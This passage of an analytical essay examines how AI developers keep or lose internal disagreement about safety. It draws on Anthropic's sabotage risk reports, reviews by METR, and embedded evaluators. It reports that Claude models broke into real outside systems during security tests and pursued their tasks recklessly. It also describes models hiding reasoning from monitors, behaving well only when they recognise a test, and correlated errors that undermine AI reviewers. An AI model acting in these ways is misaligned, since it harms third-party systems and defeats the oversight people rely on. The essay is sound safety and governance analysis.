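Hospitals offer a partial test of whether HRO practices work outside the industries where researchers first described them. Around 2007, some American healthcare organizations set out to match the reliability of nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. Genesis Health System, which served five hospitals in Iowa, reported a large fall in its rate of serious safety events after about eight years of changes to its management and culture.

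This before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of dissent. Genesis made many changes at once, so the improvement might have come from closer supervision or better procedures. Safety might also have improved at similar hospitals without such a programme. The count depends partly on what staff report, and Edmondson's nursing study suggests that a more open hospital may record more errors even as it becomes safer.

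Even if speaking up had a measured benefit, that would not necessarily show that conceptual slack helps. A nurse who stops a surgeon from operating on the wrong knee has noticed a slip, but both have the same understanding of the operation. Schulman's idea would apply if they disagreed about what was wrong with the patient.

Success in hospitals may not carry over to AI companies for other reasons too. Hospital staff can often see when a patient comes to harm, and nobody disputes that a preventable death is a failure. Schulman asks what reliability would mean for a mental hospital's treatment of an individual patient, and AI developers often have similar trouble defining it. A company that started such a programme now would also replace its models many times before the eight years were over. Employees who do not believe in the danger may work around the new procedures, and those who object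 to a pause can take their knowledge to a competitor.

Chip designers may be a closer comparison. They build something new each time, a serious fault can cost them a lot of money, and they often have a separate verification team that looks for mistakes in the designers' work. But the two teams can usually establish whether a result is wrong by checking it against the chip's specification, and AI developers have no equally complete specification of how a general-purpose model should behave.

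## How AI developers preserve or lose internal disagreement

Schulman's definition suggests three questions about any practice at an AI developer, although he did not pose them himself. Does the practice keep people who hold a different causal model of the technology? Can their model affect a decision? Does anyone keep using that model after losing an argument over it? Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has published some of its internal criticism, but other developers may have just as much disagreement.

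### Review inside the company

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team is tasked with finding possible safety mistakes by the company. In 2025 it reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial run of the written safety argument that Anthropic expects to need for more capable models. The report concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage, for example by corrupting safety research. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the team's review. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the exercise, the team saw all the same information as the report's main authors and did its own analysis of many of the results. It disputed some of their framings but agreed with the conclusion.

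The criticism had some effect. Bowman and colleagues write that drafting the report and working with its reviewers led them to substantially revise their account of the threats. This work also supported changes to training meant to make a model's written reasoning a better guide to what the model is doing. But the reviewers included METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, so these effects can't all be attributed to the Stress-Testing team. And because this was a trial run, no release depended on it, so it could not show whether the team can stop a release.

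Anthropic (2025) conceded that it had probably given Opus 4 some incentive to keep harmful information out of its reasoning, which would weaken any monitor that reads the reasoning. The company had moved away from this in newer models but had no strict policy against it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's August 2026 report, has a section headed "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot", which suggests that the problem persisted or returned.

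Bowman and colleagues rejected some objections and published without waiting for agreement. Anyone can still read those objections, as with Michael Peck's opinion at the NRC. The Stress-Testing team also kept its role as a reviewer. METR (2026) mentions receiving a draft of the team's review in its own review of the 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

### Two views of alignment training

Anthropic's researchers have also published different impressions of how well the good behavior taught in alignment training carries over to other settings. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and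 that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

These claims conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also tried training directly on cases like those in the test, which improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, the kind of failure Lindsey describes. Both could be right if most alignment training works poorly and training that teaches a model the reasons for good behavior is an exception. Any remaining disagreement would be about how widely the exception applies, which researchers could test by training a current model on reasons and then having people who had not seen the training material write the audits.

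The two views also lead to different spending priorities. Lindsey's team is moving toward work that could improve safety within 18 months, including tools that translate a model's internal activity into text for monitoring. Someone who expects training to generalize poorly has more reason to want these tools. Anthropic can afford to fund the work that each view supports, which keeps both views in use.

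A clearer disagreement was over why Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes among its listed criticisms a letter in which the company told Congress that the misconfiguration best explained the incidents. Anthropic later walked the letter back. In its own assessment, the company judged the behavior misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real.

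Fixing the network settings is enough if the misconfiguration is the whole explanation, but if the models are also reckless, that fix would hide the problem until it appeared somewhere else. Neither the letter nor the assessment reveals who inside Anthropic held which view, or whether they argued about it.

Less is public about internal disagreement at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues knew of no similar safety argument from another developer. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group and Google DeepMind an AGI Safety Council, both of which advise on the risks of advanced models, but neither company seems to have published a comparable critique by its own staff. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That access helps outsiders judge the models, but not whether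 the companies' own researchers disagree about them.

### Embedded assessors

Some AI developers have begun to bring in outside critics. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release comes too late, because the problems behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors and uses its models. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, therefore wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

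On October 15, 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR staff access to its internal AI tools, along with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says it can require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

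OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire a month later. Each assessor has an agreed scope and can publish independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. A narrow scope would particularly handicap an assessor with an unusual theory of the danger, who may need to look where the company saw no reason to.

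Anthropic let METR freely share the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure what to make of it. Rival explanations would be especially useful, but only people with access to the evidence could propose them. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgments that outsiders can't inspect.

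METR was at least able to disclose that important evidence was missing. An assessor can also uncover doubts that a company has left out of its public statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

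METR had made a similar distinction in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's previous report on the same subject (METR, 2026). It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a no. METR said it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the public text. The criticism therefore seems to have changed the argument but not the risk rating.

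### Two reasons for thinking that risk is low

METR disagreed with Anthropic most in October 2026. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, because they began before METR received embedded access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

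Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also relies on limited capabilities, claiming that the company's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. But it adds that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. For now, both accounts lead to the same rating.

An example with invented numbers shows how two people who agree that a risk is low could disagree once models become more capable. Suppose everyone calls a risk low if it is below 0.1 percent, and a model has a 0.5 percent chance of being able to carry out a catastrophic plan. An optimist about alignment sees a 1 percent chance that it has dangerous goals and a 10 percent chance that the safeguards would then fail. A skeptic puts these at 20 and 50 percent. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.0005 percent for the optimist and 0.05 percent for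 the skeptic, so both call the risk low. If a later model is 90 percent likely to be capable enough, the optimist's figure rises to 0.09 percent, which is still low, but the skeptic's rises to 9 percent, so they no longer agree.

The calculation probably understates the change, because a more capable model may also be better at evading safeguards. In its 2025 report, Anthropic expected that models would soon be able to subvert many of its alignment tests. In March, METR (2026) raised the related objection that a model might behave well because it knew it was being tested. The August report lists this among its limitations, so the objection is still being raised, though Anthropic had seen warning signs of the problem in its own models the year before.

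Schulman's definition of conceptual slack concerns an organization's members, so an outside assessor's model does not automatically count as part of the company's slack. METR's staff at Anthropic are more like the NRC's resident inspectors at Diablo Canyon than like members of the company. Their explanation would become part of Anthropic's slack if the company's researchers began using it to decide what to test. Until then it is an outside check, which Anthropic could answer in writing and otherwise ignore. METR also works with OpenAI, so a blind spot at METR could affect both companies.

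### Leaving or staying

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) reported a surge of public attention to AI risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

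Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, although he publicly put the risk of extinction above 10 percent within a decade. He also judged current models to be low-risk. Someone can accept the company's assessment of today's models and still expect later ones to be much more dangerous.

However, a person's estimate of the probability of extinction doesn't show what they think would cause it. Coxon and Hubinger may have much the same idea of how AI could go wrong but disagree about whether working at Anthropic helps. If so, the company lost a critic when Coxon left, but not necessarily a distinct view of the risks. Losing Robinson might do more to narrow the range of views, because someone who writes safety reports learns where the evidence is weaker than the wording suggests. A successor could take over the job without sharing any doubts Robinson had.

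The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which weakens complaints from within. If critics keep leaving an AI developer, the remaining staff will increasingly be people who find its usual explanations convincing.

On the other hand, a dissenter who never influences a decision contributes little by staying, and may make the company look more open than it is. If the dissenter resigns, legislators and the public learn that someone with inside knowledge rejected the company's account. But a former employee's knowledge soon goes out of date as the company trains new models. Bengio's advice therefore seems strongest for people whose objections no longer change anything, and weakest for internal reviewers who still have some influence. Embedded assessors could not fully replace those reviewers,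 because the assessors need staff who will tell them where the company's argument is weak.

### Legal protection for dissent

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks AI developers that sign it to promote a healthy risk culture. Its indicators of such a culture include letting staff challenge decisions about systemic risks, giving the staff who assess those risks enough independence, and not retaliating against workers who report such risks to the authorities. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

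California's SB 53, also from 2025, is binding but contains less about internal challenge. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at developers of the most advanced models. These developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the act, to the authorities or to someone inside the company with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and pass reports to officers and directors at least quarterly.

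Like psychological safety, these rules make it easier to voice a rival theory but do not produce one. A typical whistleblower knows of a hidden fact or a broken rule. A researcher who thinks a model behaved well only because it recognized a test may have neither to report, because the whole team can see the same results and the dispute is over what they mean. The most unusual explanation might come from an engineer outside the safety teams, whom SB 53 might not protect. The EU code's provisions on independence and challenge come closer to Schulman's idea.

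### AI systems as researchers and reviewers

AI systems now do some of the work that these disagreements depend on. Mowshowitz lists criticisms of Anthropic, including that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI development tasks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, regards this as ordinary business. The August risk report includes a review by Claude of the report's misalignment assessment. An AI reviewer works quickly and has no career to protect, but it may make the same mistakes as the models it is assessing.

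In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how often models make the same mistakes. They compared more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time.

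Two mistaken reviewers can still reveal a problem by disagreeing. At 60 percent agreement, they would disagree in 40 percent of the cases where both are wrong, compared with 67 percent if they chose at random. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, so using another company's model should help. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The models were tested on questions with known answers, and their errors in open-ended safety research may be more similar or less similar.

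*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. When one model graded another's work, it tended to favor models similar to itself. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that different models also generate similar ideas. When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most of their answers called it a river or a weaver. A manager who asks several models for rival explanations of a test result may therefore get the same explanation several times. Telling one copy of a model to argue against another is a form of assigned dissent, and both copies have the same training.

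Anthropic's investigation of the break-ins shows that an automated search can miss a serious incident. The company first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and reported three incidents. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

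People could check Claude's work by reading a random sample of transcripts, but this would do little to rule out missed incidents that are so rare. If they read 3,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts and found no missed incident, they could be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about one in a thousand transcripts contained one. There could still be about 9,000 such transcripts. It would be better to search where Claude is most likely to have gone wrong, but people would need their own theory of what Claude tends to miss.
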